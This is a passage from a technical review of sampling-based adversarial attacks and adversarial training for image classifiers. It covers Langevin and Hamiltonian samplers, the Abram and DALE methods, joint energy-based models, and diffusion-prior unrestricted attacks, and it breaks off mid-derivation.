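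Lamperski (2020), in *Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning*, proves that projected Langevin sampling approaches the right distribution on a bounded convex set even if the loss has many peaks. The error is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance the samples would have to move to correct their distribution. After T steps, this error is at most of order T^(−1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many steps.

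The constants in the bound depend on γLD², where D is the diameter of the allowed set and L limits how quickly the gradient changes. Convergence is fast if this product is below 8, but above that the constants can grow exponentially with it. The usual L∞ ball for CIFAR-10 has a diameter of 3.48, so the fast case requires γL below 0.66. At γ = 1,000, the constants can include a factor of about e⁹¹ even if L is only 0.01. Lamperski also shows that the sampler gets close to the highest loss in the ball, but the time needed may grow slightly faster than exponentially with the number of pixels. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which isn't true of ReLU networks.

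Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec (2015) prove in *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo* that a polynomial number of steps is enough when the density is log-concave. For a uniform density in n dimensions, their bound is of order n⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 3,072 and a constant of 1, that would be about 10²⁴ steps. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but it doesn't guarantee that a hundred steps are enough.

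The noise can carry a sampler out of a poor local peak, but less easily when the inverse temperature γ is high. At γ = 1,000, a dip of 0.05 in the loss lowers the density by a factor of e⁵⁰. Mądry and colleagues found dips between the end points of their PGD runs, so a sampler that has settled near one end point may take a very long time to reach another.

### Mode, mean and sample

We can calculate the posterior exactly on the toy classifier. With an L∞ budget of 0.3 around the source input (0.5, 0.5) and a density proportional to exp(γs), the two pixels are independent. The mode is the perturbation (0.3, −0.3) for any positive γ, and it gives s = 0.10, just inside the target's region.

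| γ | Mean perturbation | s at the mean | Share of samples with the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −2.00 | 0.1% |
| 1 | (0.085, −0.110) | −1.30 | 0.6% |
| 10 | (0.267, −0.275) | −0.10 | 26% |
| 50 | (0.293, −0.295) | 0.06 | 96% |

At γ = 10, the mode succeeds, but the mean fails and a single sample probably does too. Ten independent samples include at least one success 95% of the time.

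The mean falls short of the mode because it averages over the whole ball, and the ball contains no perturbations beyond the mode to balance those that fall short of it. For large γ, each pixel's average perturbation falls 1/(γ|wᵢ|) short of its limit, which lowers the log-odds by 1/γ regardless of the pixel's weight. With two pixels, the average s is therefore about 0.1 − 2/γ, which is positive only if γ exceeds 20. For a linear classifier with 3,072 pixel values, the shortfall can reach 3,072/γ, so keeping it below 0.1 could require a γ of about 30,000.

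The mode of a distribution can be unlike a typical sample, especially in high dimensions. Suppose the prior on the change to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. The most probable perturbation is then zero. But the squared L2 norm of a sample is a sum of 3,072 terms averaging 0.0001, so a typical norm is about √3,072 × 0.01, or 0.55. Nearly all samples have norms between 0.53 and 0.58, above the customary L2 budget of 0.5.

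The density at zero is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample, but there is hardly any volume near zero. The volume available at distance r grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹, which more than offsets the falling density until r reaches about 0.55. An attacker who wants an inconspicuous image may prefer the mode even though it is not typical, but drawing samples is a better way to see what most images under the prior look like.

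### A Bayesian adversary

Ding and colleagues base an attack and a training method on sampling from the Gibbs posterior with a uniform prior on the ball. The factor exp(γ × loss) favours inputs that disagree with what the network has learned. They designed it to roughly cancel exp(−loss), the usual likelihood in Bayesian learning.

At γ = 0 the density is uniform over the ball. As γ goes to infinity, it concentrates on the perturbations with the highest loss, spread evenly over them if there are several. The average loss under the density then equals the maximum loss, so training against the Bayesian attacker becomes ordinary adversarial training. The paper states once that the two problems coincide at γ = 0, but by the paper's own argument they coincide as γ goes to infinity.

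Both proposed attacks start from a random point in the ball and run projected Langevin steps. The sample attack returns the final perturbation, and the mean attack returns the average of the perturbations from every step. The printed algorithms use a noise scale of √(2h)/γ, but the stated density requires √(2h/γ). The two formulas agree at γ = 1, but at γ = 1,000 a program using the printed formula would sample at an inverse temperature of one million instead of 1,000.

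The training method, Abram (Adversarial Bayesian Particle Sampler), works as follows:

1. Keep a set of perturbations, called particles, for a training image, and start them at random points in the ball.
2. Move each particle by several projected Langevin steps with the weights fixed.
3. Compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights over all the particles.
4. Add γ times the covariance between the loss and that gradient. This term is needed because changing the weights also changes which perturbations are probable.
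5. Move the weights against the result, then continue from the current particles.

A mini-batch version of Abram uses less compute by giving each particle a different training image. Ding and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many particles, a continuous-time version of Abram converges to the best weights. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the weights, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for deep learning.

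### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The experiments compare Abram with adversarial training based on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training used 128 particles, ten Langevin steps per weight update and perturbation budgets twice as large as those in the tests. The table gives percentage accuracy for test budgets of 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness can move across the image.

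| Attack | MNIST: Abram | MNIST: mini-batch Abram | MNIST: FGSM training | CIFAR-10: mini-batch Abram | CIFAR-10: FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| PGD | 78.2 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 11.2 | 43.7 |
| Auto-PGD | 78.2 | 95.9 | 98.8 | 11.2 | 43.7 |
| Wasserstein | 86.3 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.8 | 5.1 | 62.6 | 19.0 | – |
| Bayesian sample | 92.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 62.5 | 55.8 |
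| Bayesian mean | 92.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 63.7 | 55.8 |

The paper gives 62.6 for the missing entry. This is probably a misprint, because it matches the MNIST figure and is higher than the network's accuracy without an attack.

The Bayesian attacks left accuracy on MNIST unchanged and lowered it on CIFAR-10 by less than three points. The CIFAR-10 attacks used γ = 0.001. At that setting, a difference of 20 in the loss changes the density by only 2%, so the samples are practically random noise, which fools few networks.

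On MNIST, γ was 1,000, which should concentrate the density where the loss is high. PGD found perturbations in the same ball that lowered Abram's accuracy by 14 points, but the sampler found almost none of them. The sampler probably did not run long enough to reach its intended distribution, because a confident network has a very small loss gradient and Langevin steps shrink with the gradient, while sign steps do not. The result therefore reflects the implementation more than the strength of true posterior samples as attacks.

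Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram can resist certain attacks, particularly Bayesian ones, but is weaker overall than conventional training. The finding of resistance means little if the Bayesian attacks were no stronger than noise.

The noise may also explain why Abram trained less robust networks. The mini-batch runs used γ = 1 and large steps, which gave the noise a standard deviation of 2 on MNIST, where the training budget was only 0.2, and 0.35 on CIFAR-10, where it was only 0.063. If the projection clips each pixel separately, most pixels end a step at one of their two limits, and which one is largely chance. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that training on random perturbations gives almost no protection.

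### Sampling in proportion to the loss

A milder weighting worked better in training. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) replaces the search for the worst perturbation with a search for the worst distribution of perturbations. Their optimal distribution gives no weight to perturbations whose loss is below a threshold and weights the others by how far their loss exceeds it. If that distribution is spread out, the average loss is below the maximum unless the loss is the same everywhere the distribution has weight, so the two searches coincide only as the distribution narrows.

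DALE (Dual Adversarial Learning) drops the threshold and samples perturbations with probability proportional to their loss. A perturbation with a loss of 4 is then twice as probable as one with a loss of 2. Under exp(γ × loss) with γ = 1, it would be 7.4 times as probable. The sampler follows the gradient of the logarithm of the loss and adds Laplace noise. One version of the update in the paper takes the sign of the gradient plus noise, so every pixel moves by the same amount and the noise affects only the direction. The printed algorithm does not take the sign.

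DALE also sets a limit on the loss for unmodified images and adjusts the weight on that loss during training. On CIFAR-10, its networks had better results against 20-step PGD than networks trained with PGD:

| Training method | Unmodified images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| DALE, strictest limit on the loss | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, middle setting | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, loosest limit | 82.1% | 51.7% |

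The comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because PGD training had no such limit. With a fixed weight instead of the adjustable one, DALE reached at most 49.5% accuracy under attack, with 86.4% on unmodified images. Robey and colleagues tested these networks only with FGSM and PGD, so stronger attacks could reduce the advantage.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes DALE more modestly, as similar to the best alternatives and sometimes better. It also compares DALE with PGD training at the same number of steps. With one step, DALE had 39.0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 23.7% for PGD training, but it was less accurate on unmodified images (87.2% against 92.9%). With three steps, accuracy under attack was 50.2% for DALE and 41.5% for PGD training. These results are consistent with the idea behind DALE, that training does not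 need the exact worst perturbation. Samplers that explore the ball of allowed perturbations faster remain future work.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Langevin steps explore slowly because the noise keeps changing their direction. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the current point a random momentum and lets it travel for many steps, like a puck sliding over a surface that is lower where the density is higher. It then accepts or rejects the final position using a rule that corrects for numerical error.

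*A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapts this idea to attacks with a uniform prior on the ball. It presents FGSM and PGD as special cases of its method without random momentum or the acceptance rule, and treats PGD with restarts as a set of independent chains. The stated posterior favours inputs the classifier labels correctly, but the updates raise the loss, so in practice the attack follows a density that increases with the loss.

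The HMCAM attack accumulates past gradients as momentum and adapts its step size, but it sets the momentum to zero at the start of each trajectory instead of drawing it at random. Only the acceptance rule is random, so the attack behaves more like an optimiser with momentum than a true sampler. Wang and colleagues claim only an approximate Markov chain.

They made untargeted examples on four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and tested them on all four and on one adversarially trained network. Averaging their results gives:

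| Attack | Success on the network attacked | Success on other networks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 92.7% | 40.9% |
| PGD with momentum | 94.6% | 45.0% |
| HMCAM's update, one trajectory | 94.9% | 47.1% |
| Full HMCAM, two trajectories | 96.5% | 48.1% |

Every attack in the table had 100 steps. HMCAM's examples transferred better than PGD's by 7.2 points, but most of that gain came from momentum and the new step rule. The second trajectory and the acceptance rule added only about one point. They helped more when the attack targeted VGG16, an older image network, raising the success rate on VGG16 itself from 86.8% to 93.3%.

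### Sampling the model instead of the perturbation

An attack can also use sampling while still optimising the perturbation. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attack models that have a distribution over their parameters instead of a single set of weights. These models average their predictions over that distribution, so an attacker usually has to estimate both the prediction and its gradient from samples.

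In one attack, Arce and colleagues try to move an average prediction μ(x) to a chosen value G. The gradient of the squared error is 2(μ(x) − G)∇μ(x), a product of two unknown averages. They estimate the two factors from separate samples, because using the same samples for both would generally bias the product. They then take a gradient step and project the input back into the allowed set. A second attack changes the whole distribution of predictions, including how uncertain the model appears. Both attacks produce a single optimised input.

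### When diversity is worth the cost

A Langevin step needs one gradient, as a PGD step does. Sampling takes more computation because it needs more steps, first to reach the right distribution and then to obtain nearly independent samples. For an attacker who wants one successful image, this extra computation is usually wasted.

Several different images are more useful than one when the attacker does not know which network will receive them, or when a defender may learn to block one of them. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument for testing unknown systems and for training on a wider range of examples. But the widely spread end points of Mądry and colleagues' runs suggest that random restarts of PGD provide variety with less computation than sampling.

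Restarts don't show how much posterior probability each kind of image has, because some end points attract more runs than others. A sampler can estimate these probabilities, and is also needed for decisions that depend on an average, such as Kinjo's posterior mean. But the estimates depend on γ, so they are meaningful only if the choice of γ is. On the toy classifier, 0.6% of samples succeed at γ = 1 and 96% at γ = 50.

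## When does the optimised input really look like the target class?

Neither the mode nor a sample of the attack's posterior has to resemble the target class, and some runs in the digit grid ended in blobs. Bayes' rule explains why. Let p(x | t) be the density of real images with label t, p(x) the density of all real images, and p(t) the share of images with that label. Unlike the attack's prior over inputs, p(x) describes how images actually occur. An ideal classifier returns

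p(t | x) = p(x | t) p(t) / p(x)

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x removes p(t), which is the same for every image:

∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x)

The first term on the right points toward images more typical of the target class, and the second points away from images that are common overall. A step that raises the label's probability therefore raises the ratio p(x | t)/p(x), which can be large even where both densities are almost zero and no real data lie.

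### Two classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number x and two classes are equally likely. Inputs in each class are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean −1 for the alternative class and 1 for the target. The log-odds of the target are then 2x.

| x | p(t \| x) | p(x \| t) | ∇ log p(x \| t) | ∇ log p(x) | ∇ log p(t \| x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
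| 1 | 0.881 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.238 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.054 | −2 | −2.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | −9 | −9.000000004 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

At x = 1, the centre of the target class, the gradient still points outwards, because moving further makes the alternative less likely. At x = 10, the classifier's answer has about a 2 in a billion chance of being wrong, but the target class has a density of only about 10⁻¹⁸ there.

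The classifier in this example is exactly right everywhere, so better training would not help. An input of 10 hardly ever occurs, but it is not an adversarial example, because if it did come from one of the two classes, that class would almost certainly be the target.

A norm ball helps the optimised input look like the target class only if its radius happens to suit the data. An attack that starts at −1 ends at 1 with a fixed budget of 2, and at 10 with a fixed budget of 11. If the prior over inputs were the data density p(x), the posterior would be p(x | t), and its mode would be 1.

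### Large budgets on a robust classifier

With an ordinary image classifier, the optimised input usually doesn't end up looking like a typical member of the target class. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarially-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (Golan, Ganz and Elad, 2024) describes the gradients of such classifiers as meaningless noise to a viewer. A robust classifier can't rely on non-robust features, so raising a label's probability takes changes that people can see.

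Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this property to generate images. For each class they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the real images and drew a blurry source input from it. They then ran targeted PGD under L2 on an adversarially trained classifier, with no other image model. The budgets were far larger than those in training:

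| Dataset | Training budget | Generation budget | Steps | Generation budget spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 of size 0.5 | 138 levels out of 255 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 40 | 60 of size 1 | 26 levels out of 255 |

On CIFAR-10, 60 steps of size 0.5 move the input a distance of at most 30, so the norm ball never constrained the result, and only the source input and the number of steps did.

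Two common measures of image quality use Inception, a network trained on photographs. The Inception Score is high when the network labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of the network's internal activations on generated and real images, and is lower when they are closer. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images had an Inception Score of 259, higher than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, but lower than the 332 of real images. Their FID was 36.0, worse than BigGAN's 7.4. On CIFAR-10, their Inception Score was 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.2.

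Santurkar and colleagues themselves explain why the two measures conflict. Their images are "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to transfer between networks, so another classifier is likely to label them with high confidence whether or not they look real.

The images also show only what the classifier has learned about a class. One robust classifier, trained under L∞ to separate horses from zebras, appeared to treat blue sky as a sign of a horse, and optimising a zebra toward "horse" did not produce a plausible horse. High accuracy was not necessary, though, as the network used to generate the ImageNet pictures classified only 45% of images correctly.

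The method works better from a more realistic starting point. Golan and colleagues used targeted PGD to refine images from consistency models, which generate an image in one or two steps. They also trained the robust network to tell real images from generated ones, and stopped early on images it already classified as real. The refinement improved FID on small ImageNet images by 27% for one kind of consistency model and 21% for another. The result was 11% better than refinement with a robust classifier alone. This gain is consistent with the identity, because comparing real with generated images gives the network information about p(x) that labels alone do not contain.

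### Logits as energies

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, propose that a classifier's logits already define a density over images. An energy-based model assigns each input a number E(x), its energy, and gives it a density proportional to exp(−E(x)). If the joint density of an image and a label y is exp(a_y(x))/Z, adding over the labels gives

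p(x) = exp(L(x)) / Z, where L(x) = log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ(x))

The energy of an image is −L(x). The constant Z makes the density integrate to 1, and nobody can compute it for images. Dividing the joint density by p(x) cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax probabilities.

Softmax ignores any amount c(x) added to all the logits of an image, but L(x) rises by exactly that amount. The two classes on a line show how much this matters:

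| Logits of target and alternative | Log-odds | L(10) − L(1) | Density at 10 relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and −x | 2x | 8.9 | About 7,000 times higher |
| x − x²/2 and −x − x²/2 | 2x | −40.6 | About 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as high |

The two classifiers return identical probabilities for every input. The second contains the correct data density, while the first has a density that grows without limit and can't be normalised on the whole line. Cross-entropy training depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't favour the second over the first.

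Grathwohl and colleagues therefore train on the density as well, in what they call a joint energy-based model (JEM). Each update does three things:

1. It lowers the cross-entropy on labelled images, as usual.
2. It draws approximate samples from the model's density by running 20 Langevin steps on L(x), usually starting from earlier samples.
3. It raises L on the real images and lowers it on the samples.

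On CIFAR-10, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Its FID, where lower is better, was 38.4, compared with about 25 for dedicated image generators of the time. Another test started from noise and optimised the image until the classifier gave "car" a probability above 90%. The ordinary network reached that probability on unstructured noise, an adversarially trained one on somewhat structured but unrealistic images, and JEM only on images with visible parts of a car.

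Grathwohl and colleagues sampled only loosely from their model's density. With a step size of 1, the Langevin rule requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, but they used 0.01. This raises the inverse temperature from 1 to 20,000, which makes the sampler close to plain gradient ascent. They acknowledge that choosing the noise separately from the step size biases the sampler. They also report that training often diverged and that, without the normalising constant Z, it is hard to verify that the model is learning.

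### Attack steps as sampling steps

In this notation the targeted cross-entropy loss is L(x) − aₜ(x). Lowering it raises the target's logit and tends to lower the model's density p(x) through the L(x) term.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, measured how adversarial training affects each term. The training updates consistently raised the correct label's logit on the adversarial examples, but their effect on L fluctuated around zero. The researchers concluded that ordinary adversarial training doesn't optimise L well, and that L's gradient may add noise unrelated to the label. The same robust classifier produced better images when they followed the gradient of the target's logit alone.

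Dropping L helps only if the logits carry information about the density. In the two-class example, the target's logit x − x²/2 is highest at 1, the centre of the class, but maximising the logit x moves the input ever further from the data.

Zhu and colleagues also built a training method, JEAT, that creates adversarial examples by lowering the correct logit and then maximises the joint likelihood of images and labels. It raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 7.50 to 8.80. In their most informative experiment, they trained ordinary classifiers on images with random noise instead of adversarial examples. With strong noise (24/255), the optimised inputs included recognisable cars, birds and ships. With weak noise (8/255), the shapes were hard to make out, although accuracy on unmodified images was almost the same. Training on noisy images probably helps because the data then constrain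 the classifier's answers over a wider region around each real image.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* *of Adversarial Training*, compare PGD with Langevin sampling term by term. The table leaves out step sizes, sign steps and projection:

| Update | Term for one label | Term for all logits | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
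| Untargeted PGD | −∇a_y | +∇L | No |
| Langevin sampling from p(x) | None | +∇L | Yes |
| Targeted attack | +∇aₜ | −∇L | No |
| Conditional sampling | +∇aₜ | None | Yes |
| Reinforced conditional sampling | +∇aₜ | +∇L | Yes |

Untargeted PGD and Langevin sampling share the term +∇L, which raises the model's density. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret the attack as a biased sampler and adversarial training as a biased form of maximum likelihood that uses adversarial examples instead of samples from the model. In their view, this explains why robust classifiers can generate images.

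The shared term is weaker evidence than it looks. When the classifier is confident in the correct label, L is almost equal to a_y, so the two terms of the attack nearly cancel and the sign of one of them doesn't determine whether the density rises. With the second set of logits in the example, an untargeted attack moves a source input at 1 to the left. The density p(x) rises from 0.227 to 0.242 as the input reaches 0, then falls as the attack continues. Standard adversarial training also omits a part of the likelihood gradient that would keep the correct logit similar on the original and attacked images.

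The last two rows show samplers that Wang and colleagues propose for generating images. Conditional sampling draws from the model's p(x | t). The reinforced version adds a bias toward high p(x), which improved image quality in their tests. In the example, this bias moves the mode from 1 to 0.84, slightly toward the other class.

### One network for three tasks

Joint energy-based models generate images but are much easier to attack than adversarially trained classifiers. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two approaches with a method called EB-JDAT. Each update sums three gradients. The first raises the model's density on real images and is estimated with Langevin samples, the second reduces the energy gap between each image and its adversarial version, and the third lowers the cross-entropy on adversarial examples. The training attack takes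 five steps in an L∞ ball of radius 8/255.

Their comparison on CIFAR-10 includes JEM, a faster version called JEM++, JEAT, and WEAT, an earlier energy-based form of adversarial training:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 | 8.76 |
| JEM++ | 93.7% | 41.1% | 37.1 | 8.29 |
| JEAT | 85.2% | 28.4% | 38.2 | 8.80 |
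| WEAT, its own starting images | 83.4% | 49.0% | 30.7 | 8.97 |
| WEAT, the starting images used for EB-JDAT | 83.4% | 49.0% | 177.9 | 3.50 |
| EB-JDAT, best version | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 | 8.05 |

EB-JDAT has the highest robust accuracy and the lowest FID in the table, but its accuracy is two to three points lower than that of the two JEMs. The paper's introduction gives 68.76% as the result under AutoAttack, but its detailed results attribute that figure to 20-step PGD. Jiang and colleagues ran both attacks without adjusting them to the defence, so an adaptive attack might lower the figure. The best network on *RobustBench* reaches 73.7% robust accuracy at the same budget, so EB-JDAT leads only among the methods it was compared with, most of which use the same network design.

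On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, EB-JDAT's accuracy was 63.0% on unmodified images and 32.4% under AutoAttack. WEAT's accuracy was 61.9% on unmodified images and 24.5% under AutoAttack.

WEAT's two rows come from the same network with different starting images. That change alone raised its FID from 31 to 178, so image quality can depend on the starting point as much as on the classifier. A robust classifier can also generate poor images. When trained only with cross-entropy on adversarial examples, the network kept 63.0% accuracy under AutoAttack but had an FID of 173.5, and its training collapsed at epoch 41. Adding the energy-gap term lowered FID to 42.6 and raised robust accuracy by less than two points.

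In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues trained 11 joint energy-based models (JEMs) with the same design, varying only the balance between classification and density learning. On all six benchmarks, which included image similarity and reliance on shape, a model trained on a mixture of the two objectives best matched human behaviour. Raising an image's density under the model, without any target label, also made the model's responses depend more on shape. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) still describes JEM's images as worse than those of dedicated generators and its sampling as a bottleneck. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions of JEM either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a trained generator, and almost all evaluations use images.

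### Testing whether an image belongs to the class

Since the classifier's own probability can't show whether an optimised input belongs to the target class, the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Human judgement is the usual standard for images, because adversarial examples are defined relative to a correct label, which people supply. It is slow, and people disagree. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a human consistency of 83% when people choose which of two distorted image patches is closer to a reference. On distorted photographs, people's agreement about which images they get wrong is only about 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. *Input Optimization* suggests asking people for a probability for each digit instead of one label. CIFAR-10H records such a spread of answers for CIFAR-10 photographs. Even then, a person can recognise a car in an image without knowing how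 often such an image would occur.

**An independent classifier** is faster and can process any number of images. It works best if it makes different mistakes from the classifier under attack, but adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers. In the example with two classes, every accurate classifier would assign 10 to the target, so adding more would not reveal the problem. FID is less vulnerable because it compares whole distributions, but this also means it can't score a single image. It also relies on one network's activations being an accurate measure.

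The answer is clearest when a **known ground-truth function** determines the correct label. In the earlier four-class task, anyone can recompute the label from the input and see that the narrow network was wrong. *Input Optimization* recommends this check when the classifier is a fast, differentiable stand-in for a known function such as a simulation. Digits and photographs have no such function, because many different pictures can show the same thing. The check tests only the label, so an input can pass it and still lie far outside the range that occurs in practice.

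The learned density p(x) does not reliably fill this gap. Grathwohl and colleagues tested how often a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives a CIFAR-10 image a higher density than an image from another dataset. When the other image was a photograph of a house number, JEM did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Glow, a generative model that can compute its density exactly, did so only 5% of the time. As with the Gaussian noise in the discussion of sampling, a point of high density need not be typical. Scoring images by the length of the density's gradient instead, on the theory that density changes slowly around typical images, raised JEM's figure to 83%.

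### Recognisable gradients and the data density

A robust classifier can turn noise into a recognisable dog without having learned the distribution of dog photographs. Adding the same function c(x) to every logit leaves the gradient of log p(t | x) unchanged but can arbitrarily change the density defined by the logits. A targeted attack on cross-entropy would therefore produce exactly the same images whether that density is correct or grows without limit. Recognisable images are evidence about the ratios between class densities near the path of the optimisation, and those ratios give no information about p(x).

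Zhu and colleagues follow a single logit, which is a better test because its gradient does change with c(x). The improvement they saw suggests that the logits of robust classifiers contain some information about the density. But a gradient can point toward fur and ears and still have the wrong length in places, which would make the density wrong. The choice of starting images also affects the result, as WEAT's two FID scores show.

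A more direct test would use synthetic images with a known density. For two such images, L(x₁) − L(x₂) should equal the difference in their true log-densities, since the normalising constant Z cancels. The true density of photographs is unknown, so evidence that a classifier has learned it comes from indirect measures such as FID.

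## What happens when a learned image model replaces the norm?

A norm compares two images pixel by pixel, so it is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. Suppose a handwritten 1 on the 28 × 28 MNIST grid is a white stroke 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels on and 20 off, an L2 distance of √40, or 6.3. Adding a white bar at the top, six pixels long and two thick, turns the digit into a 7 at a distance of √12, or 3.5. A Gaussian prior centred on the original therefore gives the 7 a higher density than the shifted 1. The L∞ distance is 1 for both changes, so it cannot distinguish them.

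Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, add that people can easily notice some perturbations with a small L∞ norm. Larger changes can be harder to see if they follow the shapes in the picture. A better prior would give high density to images that mean the same as the source, even if their pixels differ greatly.

### From hand-made to learned priors

The first such priors came from attempts to visualise what a network had learned. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman looked for the image that maximises

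aₜ(x) − λ‖x‖₂²

Here aₜ is the logit of the chosen label, and x is the image minus the average training image. The penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on that average. It discourages extreme pixel values but does not account for how neighbouring pixels relate.

Later methods added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, much like Fleuret's penalty on fine detail. This removes static but gives a blank image the highest prior density. Real photographs have sharp edges in some places and smooth areas in others, and a formula that favours both is hard to write by hand.

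In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a prior learned from data. They took a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and maximised aₜ(G(z)) − λ‖z‖₂² over z. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then the generator, and the weights of both stay fixed. The search can only return images that the generator can produce, and these look far more natural than images made by optimising pixels directly.

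Attackers adopted the same idea. Huang and Tang credit Song and colleagues (2018) with the term "unrestricted adversarial example", for an image that a generator produces without a norm constraint. Most recent work has replaced these early generators with diffusion models, which Huang and Tang describe as more stable to train and better at covering the range of real images.

### Adding a label gradient to a prior gradient

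To train a diffusion model, researchers add Gaussian noise to real images in many small steps and teach a network to estimate the noise in the result. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

The noise estimate also gives the gradient of a log-density. If xₜ is an image at noise level t and v is the variance of the noise in it, then approximately

∇ log p(xₜ) = −(estimated noise) / √v

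where the estimate is scaled to have unit variance. This gradient, known as the score, points toward images that are more probable at that noise level. The model can therefore supply a prior gradient without anyone computing the density itself.

Classifier guidance steers generation toward a label y by adding a second gradient:

∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

This rearranges the identity used earlier to explain why optimised inputs can drift away from the data. In the example of two classes on a line, the prior gradient at 3 is −2.005 and the label gradient is 0.005. Their sum, −2, pulls the input back toward the centre of the target class, whereas the label gradient alone would push it further out.

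In practice, people usually multiply the label gradient by a weight c, which makes the target density proportional to p(x)p(y | x)ᶜ. With c = 5, the density in the two-class example peaks at about 1.43 instead of 1. A larger c gives images that the classifier labels more confidently but that are less typical of the class.

In classifier guidance, developers normally train the classifier on noisy images so that its gradient is useful at every step, and they want the image to match the label. An attacker has to use a fixed classifier, usually trained only on clean images, and wants an image that doesn't match the target label. The prior must therefore keep the image close to its original meaning while the label gradient moves it toward the target label.

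Classifier-free guidance needs no separate classifier. The diffusion model estimates the noise twice, once with the label and once without, and the difference between the two estimates acts as the label gradient.

### A victim and a distance

Zhang and colleagues turned this combination into a general account of attacks. They define an adversarial distribution as the product of two factors:

p_adv(x | x₀, t) ∝ p_vic(x | t) · p_dis(x | x₀)

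The victim distribution p_vic is proportional to exp(−c₂f(x, t)), where f is the attack's loss on the classifier for target label t. The distance distribution p_dis is high for images that resemble the source input x₀. If p_dis is proportional to exp(−c₁D(x₀, x)) for some distance D, the product p_vic·p_dis is the Gibbs posterior of a penalised attack, up to normalisation.

Their first theorem connects this product to an algorithm. If projected Langevin sampling runs inside the pixel box on the penalised objective c₁D + c₂f, then over a long run its samples follow a density proportional to exp(−c₁D − c₂f), which splits into exactly the two factors. The proof takes the long-run behaviour from Lamperski's result, so it needs the same conditions, such as a gradient that changes smoothly. The theorem gives no guarantee for a short run.

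The gain comes from the next step. Nothing requires p_dis to come from a formula for distance, so Zhang and colleagues fit it with a generative model in one of two ways:

- **Chosen transformations.** The attacker lists changes that preserve meaning, such as rotating, moving or gently warping a digit. An energy-based model then learns the distribution of many transformed copies of the one source image.
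- **Fine-tuning.** The attacker takes a diffusion model that has already learned from many photographs and trains it further on the source image. It then produces variations on that image.

The first method makes the attacker's opinion about meaning explicit in a list, which someone who disagrees can change. The second relies on whatever the diffusion model has learned about how photographs vary.

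With an energy-based model, each sampling step adds the gradients of the two log-densities and some noise. A diffusion model is harder to use because its intermediate images are noisy, while the victim classifier is designed for clean images. Zhang and colleagues estimate the clean image at each of the T steps, compute the classifier's loss on that estimate, and give each step a 1/T share of the victim's factor.

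Their second theorem describes the result. An ordinary denoising step draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. If the classifier's loss is nearly linear close to μ, multiplying by the victim's share gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and a shifted mean:

new mean = μ + (c/T) Σg

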